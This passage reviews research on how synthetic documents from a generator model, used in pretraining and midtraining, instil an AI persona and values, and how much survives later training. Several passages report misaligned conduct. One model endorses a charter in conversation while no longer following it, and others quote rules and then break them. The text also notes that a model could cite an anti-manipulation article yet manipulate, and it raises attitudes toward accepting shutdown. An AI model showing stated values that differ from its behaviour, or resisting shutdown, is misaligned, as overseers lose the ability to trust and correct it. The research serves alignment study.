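An article number works much like a marker trait, since a model is unlikely to produce the right one by accident. But the developer told the generator to include the citations, and another generator would probably have included them too. The test therefore shows at which stage the model learned to cite articles, but not which generator it learned this from. A model could also cite an article against manipulation and still manipulate someone.

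The same test would be harder to run on a trait like deference, which has no number attached. The developer would have to find and remove every chat example in which the assistant defers, including those where only its tone is deferential.

### When the later training matches the earlier persona

In a second test, Minder and colleagues varied the chat answers. One set kept the original answers to the prompts, most of which came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For the other set, the Qwen generator answered the same prompts, guided by the constitution and in the voice of the persona from the reflections.

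Training on reflections from the start improved choices in risky dilemmas only when the later answers matched the earlier persona. With matching answers, the model with early reflections chose the risky option 18 points less often than the control model. The gap had been under 3 points at the end of pretraining. The benefit of matching depended much less on early reflections in tests of choices that fit the constitution and of resistance to harmful requests.

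The result also varied with model size. In the smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, early reflections lowered risky choices by only about 2 points, even with matching answers. Each size had only one training run per condition, so it isn't certain that size caused the difference.

Matching changed several things at once, since Qwen replaced the original writers and the new answers followed the constitution and were shorter, totaling 76 million tokens instead of 119 million. Because Qwen also wrote the reflections, we can't tell whether the earlier training needed matching values or a matching writer. If the writer matters, a generator's influence may be small when it writes only the stories and much larger when it also writes the chat answers.

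A two-by-two swap would separate these explanations. Two generators, A and B, would each write a set of reflections and a set of chat answers under the same constitution. The developer would pretrain one model on each set of reflections, then post-train one copy of each model on A's answers and another copy on B's. The invented results below give the share of dilemmas in which each of the four resulting models chose the safe option.

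| Writer of the reflections | Chat answers by A | Chat answers by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% |
| B | 62% | 58% |

Replacing B's reflections with A's adds 8 points if A also writes the answers, but only 2 if B does. If the two effects simply added up, the model trained entirely on A's text would score 58 + 2 + 4 = 64%. It scores 70%, which suggests that having the same writer at both stages matters, though A's two sets of text may reinforce each other for some other reason. Adding a third generator would show whether models with one writer throughout always score higher than the sum of the two effects.

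A well-funded laboratory could afford this experiment. Qwen's reflections and the model trained on them already exist. By Minder and colleagues' estimates, gpt-oss-120b, one of the generators they rejected, could write a second set of reflections in about 5,400 hours on GH200 chips. Pretraining another 3-billion-parameter model would take 6,300 hours, and Qwen's chat answers took only about 160 hours to write. The total is roughly 12,000 hours, plus a little for post-training. Each repeat of a pretraining run would add 6,300 hours. The smaller models would need much less compute, but they hardly showed the effect that the experiment is meant to explain.

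The same design would work with stories in place of reflections. Testing stories in midtraining would take much less compute, since every version could start from the same base model.

### How much survives later training

Later training can also erase what a model learned from synthetic documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, from September 2026, examined this in an invented world where an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter whose rules for sharing out work ignore price. Another described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. Each model was midtrained on 190 million tokens from one set and was then trained on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice.

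The documents then determined which policy the models followed when the policies conflicted. The model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite policy lowered those rates to 13% and 46%.

In conversation, the model that had read about the charter discussed and endorsed it about equally often with or without the 164 conflicting examples. The midtraining would therefore have seemed intact on a questionnaire, even though the behaviour had largely gone.

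Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples carried over only partly. A GLM model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model that hadn't read about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when general descriptions replaced every document that showed a dispatcher applying those two rules. This suggests that stories, which show characters acting, might teach a model a trait better than essays about it.

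The effect of the charter documents also depended on the method of later training. In another Gemma model, the documents made a difference of 34 points after training on examples, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, before choosing the cheaper crew anyway. Most of these experiments used one artificial task and a single run per condition, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

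The other studies that *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reviews have conflicting results on how durable the effects of midtraining are. OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, and found no clear improvement on more realistic tests. In another study, training on a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when models came under active pressure.

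Some of the disagreement may come from the content of the later training. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned compassion towards animals in midtraining. Training it to be helpful then weakened the compassion significantly, while training it to write code did not. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned the same behaviour from examples, one of which had first been trained on documents explaining it. After further training on unrelated material, the version trained on the documents lost much less of the behaviour, although this was a single run.

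A model can also retain traces of text that no longer affects its behavior. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) applied the same post-training to an OLMo 2 model that had been trained on certain documents in midtraining and to a control that had not. About nine tenths of the measurable difference between them remained afterward. That difference is evidence that a model was trained on a document, which is much weaker than evidence that it behaves as the document describes.

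These results suggest, though nobody has tested this, that a generator's influence will last longest on behavior that later training rarely covers. Every chat answer has a tone and a typical sentence length, so training on a few thousand answers by another model could replace the generator's style. But few ordinary chats involve an AI deciding whether to accept being shut down. An attitude learned from stories about that situation might survive because nothing in later training contradicts it.

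Traits learned from the stories can seem to survive later training when the generator also supplies the later data. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on chemistry, the models' values weakened. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original chat set restored those values. But Qwen had written the examples, so they may have taught the values again instead of preserving what the model had learned from the reflections. To measure what lasts from the stories alone, a developer should take all later answers from people or an unrelated model, train every successor on the same answers, and test the successors before and after each stage.
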